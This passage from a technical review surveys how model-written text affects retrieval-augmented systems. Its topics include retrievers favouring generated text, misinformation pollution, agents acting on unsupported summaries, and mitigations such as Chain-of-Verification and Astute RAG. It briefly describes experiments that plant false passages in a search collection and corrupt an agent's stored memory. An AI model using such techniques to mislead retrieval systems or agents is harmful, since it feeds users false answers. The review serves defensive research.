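Contriever favoured human text until its developers trained it on MS MARCO, a dataset of search queries paired with passages labelled as relevant. It strongly favoured human text after training on human-written Natural Questions passages (41.7 for human text against 14.6 for rewritten text), but favoured rewritten text after training on Llama 2's rewrites of those passages (22.1 against 36.7).

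A larger study, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), points to the same cause. It compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on labelled search results favoured model-written text on every dataset, while the other eight gave mixed results. Passages labelled as relevant in MS MARCO tend to be more predictable and use slightly more specific words than the other passages. Model-written passages differ from human ones in the same ways, so a retriever can learn to treat these qualities as signs of relevance. Keyword search doesn't consistently favour either kind of text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

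Researchers agree less on how much predictability matters. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, had Llama 2 rewrite documents with varying randomness in its choice of tokens. The less random versions had lower perplexity, meaning their text was more predictable, and received higher relevance scores on average. The team estimated the causal effect of perplexity on these scores for six retrievers on three datasets, and 10 of the 18 estimates were negative and statistically significant.

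These estimates rely on the strong assumption that authorship affects the ranking only through the difference in perplexity between human and model-written documents. If retrievers also favour model-written text because it is more focused, as Dai and colleagues suggest, the method wrongly attributes that preference to perplexity. Xion and Nejdl checked pairs of human and rewritten passages directly, using perplexities computed with each retriever's own network. The passage with lower perplexity got the higher relevance score only about half the time, as it would by chance. Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and relevance scores.

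A ranking preference for model-written text doesn't by itself cause wrong answers, because the rewritten documents were meant to say the same things as the originals. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that answer accuracy stayed stable even when model-written pages made up 67% of the available pages and over 80% of the search results. The preference becomes harmful if a false model-written page displaces a true human one. This could easily happen, but the experiments with faithful rewrites don't measure how often.

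### False passages in the document collection

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (Pan et al., 2023) directly measured how model-written documents affect a question-answering system's answers. The researchers used a generate-then-read prompt to have GPT-3.5 write one background document for each test question, then added these documents to the collection that the system searched. They tested 1,500 questions from Natural Questions and 1,534 about Covid-19 news from 2020. In this part of the experiment, they did not ask GPT-3.5 to write false information, so any errors in its documents were unprompted.

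One question was about the minimum vaccine effectiveness Anthony Fauci hoped for in June 2020. The accepted answer was 70%, but according to the generated document, he would be satisfied with 50%.

The table shows exact-match scores before and after the team added the documents. The trained reader had learned to answer questions from up to 100 passages, while GPT-3.5 received ten.

| Search method and reader | Natural Questions: before | After | Covid news: before | After |
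|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, trained reader | 49.7 | 47.4 | 23.6 | 20.1 |
| BM25, trained reader | 41.2 | 39.3 | 29.0 | 18.9 |
| DPR, GPT-3.5 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 20.5 | 16.8 |
| BM25, GPT-3.5 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 19.8 |

The added passages made up only about 0.02% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.1% of the news passages, but they lowered scores by up to 2.3 points on Natural Questions and 12.8 on Covid news. The small shares make the systems seem more fragile than they were, because the model had written each document for one of the test questions. The real web may not have a false page about the exact question a user asks.

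Scores fell much further when the team planted errors on purpose. With keyword search and GPT-3.5 as the reader, adding ten rewordings of a false answer lowered the Natural Questions score from 28.2 to 3.5. This shows what an attacker could do, but it is weak evidence of how much harm a model's accidental mistakes cause.

Model-written pages also strongly influence newer models. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer questions from web pages, then expand some of their answers into online articles. The articles replaced the original pages or joined them in a searchable pool, and the cycle repeated. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model's ten answers ended up essentially the same. When GPT-5.2 searched a growing pool to answer 742 questions, such as who the best Twitch streamers are, the share of questions with uniform answers rose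 from 7% to 74%.

The models also cited these articles more often than their share of the references would predict. Druck and Smith attribute this to a preference for the model's own text, which remained after they controlled for quality. But each article was an expanded answer to the exact question, which alone could make it easier to use.

The experiment shows a loss of variety rather than accuracy, because it excluded questions with a single correct answer. The same cycle could entrench a false answer to a factual question, but this is an inference. Some of the conditions for it already exist. An AI-text detector classed 42.7% of the references that ChatGPT cited for Druck and Smith's questions in June 2026 as wholly or partly AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January. Detectors make mistakes, and the share may be lower for other subjects, because most of the questions asked for comparisons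 of things such as products and businesses.

### Notes that an agent writes for itself

An agent on a long task can fill its context window with tool results and its own earlier steps. Many systems use compaction, in which a model summarizes the older history and the system removes the original. Compaction is now routine, according to *Slipstream* (2026), and systems often trigger it well before the window is full. The agent continues from the summary and usually can't check it against the text it replaced.

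In *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna attempted 90 tasks in simulated apps three times each and wrote the summaries itself. In one task, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The model summarized this as a to-do item to send the movie list. The agent then sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

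The team analysed 35 failed runs. In 29 of them, the model caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in what the apps had returned, three contradicted it, and only four were supported by it.

These measurements show agents acting on their own unsupported notes, but not how often such notes cause failure. The analysis covered only failed runs, and agents in successful runs probably carry out summary entries too. Min and Chen's main experiment is better evidence of a causal effect, because removing unsupported entries made the agents more reliable.

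Unsupported entries can be true. Across all the summaries, 67.7% of the to-do items and 86.1% of the pending user requests had no source in the app outputs or the previous summary, compared with 3.4% of entries recording exact identifiers. The user's original instructions didn't count as a source, so an accurate restatement of the task could count as unsupported.

Other experiments plant an error and measure its effects. *MemDoctor* (2026) put wrong values into the stored memory of an agent based on Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that handles text and images. The failure rate was 43 percentage points higher than in a control, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the false values were still in memory.

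Errors can spread without anyone planting them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a driving agent that stored its past runs and used them as examples for new ones. It performed worse than a version whose memory held the correct driving paths instead of its own. The tasks and memory rules were otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that the agent's stored mistakes affected its later work.

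An agent may follow a misleading memory even after finding the right answer. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), stored examples had led an agent to associate the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. On a new problem, it recognised that the answer was 61 but still doubled it and answered 122.

Errors can also carry over when an agent repeatedly rewrites its memory, because it builds each version from the last. *KEEPER* (2026) describes new memories that keep a valid fact together with a false claim from the previous version. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule in memory changes the way the agent acts, and the agent then derives the same rule again from the record of those actions. This resembles snowballing within a passage, but the error can outlast the task in which it began.

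### Answers that have changed since training

A passage that a model writes from its weights can't include events after its training data ends, unless the prompt supplies them. It may present a former office holder or an old price as current. The statement was once true, and the passage may not indicate that it is out of date.

Suppose the passages a model writes are right on 90% of questions whose answers haven't changed since training and wrong on all the others, while up-to-date retrieved documents are right on 80% of both kinds. If a share *c* of the answers has changed, the self-written passages are right on 0.9 × (1 − *c*) of all questions, which is better than the retrieved documents only if *c* is below one in nine. A preference for self-written passages that improves accuracy soon after training can therefore reduce it later, even though the model hasn't changed.

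The usual benchmark, Natural Questions, can't show this decline and may even show the opposite. Pan and colleagues followed earlier work and searched a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, but their generator, GPT-3.5, had trained on more recent text. If an answer had changed in between, the model's passage could be more up to date than the retrieved document and still be scored as wrong. Yu and colleagues attributed the weaker results of generated passages on this benchmark to changing answers, but those results don't show which source was out of date.

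The heavy losses on Covid news are more relevant to the problem, but they don't measure it directly. The team chose questions from 2020 because GPT-3.5 knew little about events after 2021, so its errors were more likely to come from patchy knowledge of the news than from a training cutoff. HyDE might also do worse when answers change, because a passage naming a former office holder could steer the search towards older documents, but Yoon and colleagues didn't test changed facts separately.

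The clearest measurements of outdated text come from studies of agents' memory. *HaluMem* (2025) lists the main ways an update can fail: the system may alter an old entry incorrectly, miss the new information or keep conflicting versions. When *MemDoctor* made the memory lose an update, the agent failed on 45% of the affected questions, while the control had no failures. The new information had appeared in the conversation, but the agent answered from a memory that no longer contained it.

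## Methods that reduce misplaced trust in self-written text

A system can guard against false self-written text by checking the draft, sorting the passages before the reader sees them, telling the reader where each passage came from, or adjusting the reader's word choices while it answers. Researchers have tested all four kinds of method, mostly on models from 2023 and 2024. How well they work depends largely on whether they bring in information from outside the model.

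### Checking a draft without showing it to the checker

In Chain-of-Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft's claims, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tested the method on Llama 65B, an open model, without a search engine or other tools. In their example, a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. When the model is asked separately where she was born, it answers Chicago, and the revised list leaves her out.

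Models often reject their own false claims when asked about them separately, and the method relies on this. The team therefore varied what the model could see while it answered the check questions. The table shows the percentage of listed names that were correct and the percentage of biographical facts that an automatic checker could support.

| What the model did | Lists of people by birthplace | Harder lists | Biographies |
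|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17 | 12 | 55.9 |
| Answered the checks with the draft in view | 29 | 15 | 60.8 |
| Answered all the checks in one new prompt, draft hidden | 36 | 21 | not tested |
| Answered each check in its own prompt, draft hidden | 32 | 22 | 63.7 |
| The same, then compared each answer with the draft | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on every task. If the sentence about the Marlby works is in the context, "Marlby" becomes a likely answer to any question about where the railway built its engines. In a new prompt, the model has only the question and its weights, so the draft can't influence the answer. For biographies, though, the explicit comparison at the end added more (7.7 points) than hiding the draft (2.9).

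A check question can still reveal the draft's answer. "How many people did the Marlby works employ?" includes the name of the town, which an open question such as "In which town did the railway build its locomotives?" leaves out. Dhuliawala and colleagues found a related problem with yes-or-no checks. On the harder lists, 19% of names were correct with yes-or-no checks, compared with 22% with open questions. ChatGPT also tended to agree with a claim phrased as a yes-or-no question, whether or not it was true.

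Revision also removes some correct material. On the birthplace lists, the best version cut the average number of wrong names per question from 2.95 to 0.68, but correct names also fell from 0.59 to 0.38. The biographies lost much less correct material. Multiplying the number of facts by the share supported gives roughly 9.3 supported facts before revision and 8.8 after, while unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5. The method needs several extra calls to the model, although the checks can run in parallel.

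Hiding the draft can't supply a fact that is missing from the model's weights. If the weights favour the wrong answer, Marlby, the check will confirm the mistake. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the same warning about specialised subjects such as engineering.

### Self-checking in newer models

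*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) found no gain from Chain-of-Verification on four much stronger models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The models had to give facts such as the molecular formulas of drugs. Simple self-criticism, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer, changed the error rate for formulas by at most one percentage point. For formation energies, a measure of how stable a compound is, it raised the error rate from 31% to 38%, because the revisions corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 right ones wrong.

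Differences in the questions may explain why the results differ from those of 2023. Llama 65B answered about 70% of the check questions on the birthplace lists correctly, so it could often give the right answer on points its drafts got wrong. In the chemistry test, the models made no errors in the formulas of well-known compounds but got 58% wrong for the most recent ones, which probably appeared rarely or never in their training data.

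Checking claims against a database worked far better. Polat and colleagues' program extracts each claim, looks it up, and gives the model the correct value if the claim is wrong. The share of wrong formulas fell from 22% to 4%. Most of the improvement came from Qwen3-235B (46% to 1%) and DeepSeek v4 Pro (20% to 2%). GPT-5.5 already had only 1% wrong, and the change for Claude Sonnet 5, from 10% to 8%, was not statistically significant.

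They describe the result of any such check with a formula:

*e*₁ = *e*₀(1 − *d* × *r*) + (1 − *e*₀) × *f* × *b*

Here *e*₀ and *e*₁ are the error rates before and after, *d* is the share of wrong claims that the check detects, and *r* is the share of those that the model then repairs. The last term is the damage to correct claims, where *f* is the share of them that the check flags by mistake and *b* is the share of those flagged that the rewrite spoils. For formulas, *e*₀ was 0.22, *d* was 0.82 and *r* was 0.97. Without the damage term, the predicted error rate is 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or about 4.5%, close to the 4% observed.

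The formula shows why a warning alone achieves little. When the team also flagged formation energies that varied across eight samples from the same model, detection rose from 19% to at least 94%, but accuracy didn't improve. The check also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values, and it didn't provide a correct value to copy, so only 46% of the flagged answers were correct on the next attempt. In a background passage, disagreement between samples also becomes a poorer signal after the first error.

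No database covers every fact that a background passage might contain, so a question-answering system usually has to check its claims against retrieved text. *PAVE* (2026) extracts premises from that text and tests whether they support the draft answer, which is a stricter test than checking whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other.

### Pairing passages that agree

Another approach is to compare generated and retrieved passages before the reader model uses them. *Merging Generated and Retrieved Knowledge for Open-Domain QA* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) presents COMBO, a system built on the idea that an answer is more likely to be right if both kinds of passage support it. Of 100 InstructGPT passages the researchers read, 94 contained a plausible answer, but 48 of those answers were wrong.

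COMBO first scores every possible pair of one generated and one retrieved passage. One small model estimates the probability that the retrieved passage contains the right evidence. If that probability is 50% or less, the pair scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a second model's estimate of the probability that the generated passage also supports the right answer. A matching algorithm then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total score, and the reader model receives them best first.

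Nobody had hand-labelled pairs of generated and retrieved passages for consistency, so Zhang and colleagues produced training examples by removing passages and checking whether a reader model still answered correctly. Suppose the model answers correctly from ten retrieved passages, fails when one is removed, and succeeds again when a generated passage replaces it. The generated passage and the removed one then count as consistent, provided the model also answers correctly when given both.

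The table shows exact-match scores with ten passages of each kind and a specially trained reader.

| How the system combined the passages | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pairing | 52.7 | 74.2 | 51.1 | 61.6 |
| In random pairs | 53.3 | 74.2 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| In COMBO's pairs | 54.2 | 74.6 | 53.0 | 61.6 |

COMBO gained 1.3 points on average on the first three sets, and random pairing accounts for nearly 0.4 of that. It gained nothing on HotpotQA, where the reader has to combine facts. Training the reader took about 27% longer and used 23% more memory than without pairing, not counting the two scoring models. Even choosing pairs using the correct answers would have raised the Natural Questions score only to 55.6, so a better scoring model couldn't add much.

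The gain was largest, at 4.4 points, on the 1.6% of Natural Questions with the most conflict between retrieved and generated passages. In this group, COMBO recovered most of the accuracy lost by adding generated passages, but its score of 61.0 was still slightly below the 61.8 for retrieved passages alone. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that COMBO keeps its advantage over retrieved passages alone when there is a lot of conflict.

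COMBO always puts the generated passage first in each pair. When the team shuffled the order within pairs, the score on a development set fell from 52.3 to 50.8, the largest drop from any change they tried. They believe the fixed order lets the reader model learn to rely on the retrieved passage when the two conflict. COMBO may therefore help partly because the order shows the model which passage was generated.

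### Can a ranking model spot a false passage?

A simpler filter would score each generated passage and discard the false ones. This is hard because a false passage can match the question as well as a true one does. COMBO's scoring models correctly labeled 78% of 150 pairs as compatible, conflicting or irrelevant, but they could compare each generated passage with a retrieved one.

ConflictsQA is a dataset for testing filters using only generated passages. It adds these passages to existing questions and answers. GPT-4o wrote only true passages, while open models such as Llama and Gemma wrote both true ones and plausible false ones. The tests covered embedding models, which turn the question and the passage into separate vectors, and cross-encoders, which read the two together.

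Some of these models had been pruned, with parts of the network removed to save memory. Pruned models held up well when the true passages came from GPT-4o, whose text was relatively easy to distinguish from the false passages, but did much worse on fully conflicting data. This suggests that a ranking model can seem to detect falsehood when it is responding to differences in wording. A filter for self-written text can't rely on such differences, because the same model writes both the true and the false passages. The dataset also measures only how well models rank passages, so it doesn't show how much a filter would improve the reader's answers.

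### Labelling each source

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, kept the self-written passage but told the reader where it came from. Their method needs no training and works through three steps:

1. The model writes at most one background passage. The prompt asks for accurate information and allows the model to write nothing if it has nothing reliable to add.
2. The system labels this passage as the model's own memory and the others as retrieved. The model then groups passages that agree, separates those that conflict and drops irrelevant ones.
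3. The model derives an answer from each group and picks the most reliable one.

By default, the method combines its last two steps in a single prompt, so it needs only one extra call, to write the passage. Wang and colleagues report that the method used less than 5% more tokens than ordinary retrieval.

They tested it on about 1,000 questions from four sets, with ten web pages from Google for each question. The table shows the percentage answered correctly.

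| Reader | No passages | Retrieved only | Retrieved and self-written, without the grouping steps | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5 | 55.5 | 53.6 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3 | 53.7 | 54.7 | 59.2 |
| Mistral Large | 51.1 | 54.7 | 52.7 | 59.9 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 40.2 | 48.3 | 48.7 | 51.3 |

Simply adding self-written passages lowered the score for two of the four models. With Astute RAG, all four did better than with retrieved passages alone, though the smallest model gained least. When Claude gave different answers with and without retrieval and one was right, Astute RAG chose correctly about 80% of the time. Always trusting retrieval would have been right in 52.6% of these conflicts. GPT-4 chose correctly in only 61.5% of Tan and colleagues' Natural Questions conflicts, but it was an older model tested with different passages.

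The labels contributed little. Most of the gain probably came from making the model write down the conflict and compare the answers. Without the labels, Gemini's overall score fell from 59.2 to 58.6, or about six questions, which could easily be chance. The labels seemed to help on Natural Questions (50.2 with them, 48.1 without) and to hurt on TriviaQA (81.6 with them, 82.3 without). Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, concludes that it is still unclear when a model can use such labels to identify the better source.

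In the railway example, Astute RAG gives the reader two chances to avoid the error. If the model is unsure about the locomotive works, it may decline to write a passage, so "Marlby" never enters the prompt as an answer. Claude declined fairly often, writing an average of only 0.69 passages per question. If the model does write the false passage, the next prompt labels it as memory and the local history as a retrieved source. The model has to put the two in separate groups because they name different towns. While doing this, it may notice that the local history places the engine works at Corrand and the offices at Marlby, which would explain the mistake.

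The method doesn't guarantee that the model will then choose "Corrand". *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) lists how often a claim appears and how confident the model is among the criteria for the final choice. If the system allowed several self-written passages, the frequency criterion could again count one source more than once. The confidence criterion also favours "Marlby" if the model's weights do.

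The published tests of Astute RAG used models from 2024. Some 2026 models take a source's track record into account far more reliably, so labels might help them more, but this is untested.

### Using the passage only to find the conflict

*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a self-written passage to find the important parts of the retrieved text. The model lists the knowledge that a question requires, writes a passage from that list, and breaks the passage into short factual statements. The system splits the retrieved text into chunks and selects those most similar to the statements. The model answers from the selected chunks, judges whether the answer is reliable, and goes back to the full text if it isn't.

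The self-written statements guide the selection, but the final answer is meant to come from the retrieved text. This resembles HyDE applied to a single document. A false statement about the Marlby works can still lead the system to the chunk about engines, because both concern where the railway built its engines. It could also lead to a chunk about Marlby station, so it matters that the system can return to the full text.

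With Llama 3.1 8B, the method raised the average score on four test sets from 67.0 to 81.9. Removing the step that writes the passage lowered that score by only 1.9 points, while removing the final reasoning stage lowered it by 22.2. So most of the benefit came from having the model examine the evidence in stages.

These scores measure how closely a model follows the text more than whether its answers are true. For two of the sets, researchers had replaced the correct names in the documents with wrong ones, and an answer counted as correct if it followed the altered document. A third set includes an invented report about a planet called Tranus-4. High scores on such tests show that a method can stop a model from falling back on its own beliefs, which is useful when the document is right, as in the railway example. On unaltered documents, accuracy rose slightly, from 84.0% to 85.3% on one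 set and from 95.2% to 96.6% on another.

### Telling the model to prefer the truth

The easiest remedy is to warn the model in the prompt. In *When Context Misleads* (August 2026), Jin, Yang and Chen told five open models that the context might be misleading and that they should give the factually correct answer if it conflicted with what they knew. When the context was misleading, the models still gave its false answer 57.9% of the time and the true answer 25.8% of the time. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% correctly without any context, but 42.0% with the instruction and a misleading context.

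The instruction had some effect. On one set of questions, Phi-4 gave the false answer 98.4% of the time when told to follow the context strictly, and the true answer 46.2% of the time when told to prefer the truth. Qwen3-32B hardly changed, giving 99.0% false answers under the first instruction and 10.0% true answers under the second.

Jin and colleagues therefore changed how the model picks its words, in a method called intent-guided decoding (IGD). At each token, it compares three sets of probabilities. One comes from the full prompt, one from a prompt that tells the model to follow a relevant snippet of the context, and one from prompts without any context, averaged over three wordings. The final probability of a token *v* is proportional to

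*p*(full) × [*p*(context) / *p*(memory)]^*λ*,

where all three probabilities are for *v*. A positive *λ* moves the answer towards the context and a negative one towards the model's memory. The system sets *λ* from the user's instruction and from how certain each source is. It leaves the probabilities nearly unchanged if the context and memory agree. Before this step, a filter can replace the whole answer with the one from memory, but only if memory strongly favours it and the full prompt doesn't favour the context's answer.

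The table shows average accuracy on three sets with correct contexts and three with misleading ones. In both conditions, the prompt included an instruction to prefer the truth. The last column shows how well the models answered the questions from the misleading sets without any context.

| Reader | Correct context: instruction only | Correct context: IGD | Misleading context: instruction only | Misleading context: IGD | No context |
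|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7 | 82.3 | 17.3 | 65.7 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.2 | 81.4 | 30.0 | 73.9 | 81.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.3 | 77.3 | 32.5 | 56.9 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.7 | 79.7 | 35.6 | 58.8 | 66.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.9 | 69.1 | 13.4 | 42.6 | 60.3 |

IGD greatly improved accuracy on misleading contexts but lowered it by two to five points on correct ones. It requires access to token probabilities, which providers of commercial models often restrict, and must compute five sets of these probabilities for each token.

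It would probably fail on the railway question. Suppose the prompt contains only the retrieved passage, and the probabilities for the town are as follows.

| Source of the probabilities | Corrand | Marlby |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Context snippet | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Memory | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The filter doesn't act, because the full prompt favours Corrand. An instruction to prefer the truth normally makes *λ* negative. If *λ* is −0.5, Corrand gets 0.7 × (0.9 / 0.2)^−0.5 = 0.33 and Marlby gets 0.3 × (0.1 / 0.8)^−0.5 = 0.85. Marlby's share is then 0.72, so IGD turns a correct answer into a wrong one. An instruction to follow the context would make *λ* positive. If *λ* were 0.5, Corrand's share would be 0.93.

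Adding the self-written passage doesn't help. IGD chooses its snippet by matching words in the question, so it would probably choose the sentence that names Marlby. The context and memory would then agree on the wrong town, leaving IGD no conflict to correct. The method protects a model that knows the answer from a misleading document, but models usually write false passages when they don't know the answer.

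Decoding methods that favour context have the opposite weakness. Context-aware decoding further raises the probability of words that a passage already makes more likely. Huang points out that if the passage contains a wrong date, the method may make that date more likely. With the false passage about the Marlby works in the prompt, it would raise the probability of "Marlby".

### The cost of distrust

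A method that resists context is worth using only if the context is wrong often enough. With Qwen2.5-14B, IGD lowered accuracy by 4.8 points when the context was correct and raised it by 43.9 points when the context was misleading. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than 4.8 / (4.8 + 43.9), or about 10%, of contexts are misleading. The same calculation gives thresholds from about 5% for Qwen3-32B to 15% for Llama 3 8B. These figures apply to facts that the models often know. For obscure subjects, which the models know less about, the gain would be smaller and the threshold higher.

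Other methods achieved similar resistance to misleading contexts but lost much more accuracy on correct ones. Comparing the model's confidence in its own answer with its confidence in the context's answer raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on misleading contexts to 66.3%, about the same as IGD, but lowered its accuracy on correct contexts from 84.7% to 53.6%. MADAM-RAG, in which several model instances discuss the documents, reached 59.6% on misleading contexts and 70.4% on correct ones. Strengthening the correction in IGD also improved resistance but made the model use good evidence less.

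Pushing a reader towards the context can also increase other errors. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues tested two context-favouring decoding methods on altered documents, and counted how often Llama 3.1 8B ignored the document and repeated its closed-book answer. On one set, the methods lowered this rate from 16.4% to 9.0% on average, but answers that picked the wrong item from the document rose from 7.1% to 16.4%. FaithfulRAG reduced both kinds of error, to 9.0% and 3.1%.

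A system can also decline to answer when its sources conflict, which replaces wrong answers with missing ones. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports that several methods reduce errors mainly by declining to answer, and so lose many correct answers too. The paper's own method loses far fewer correct answers, but it requires the developer to retrain the model to verify facts as part of its reasoning.
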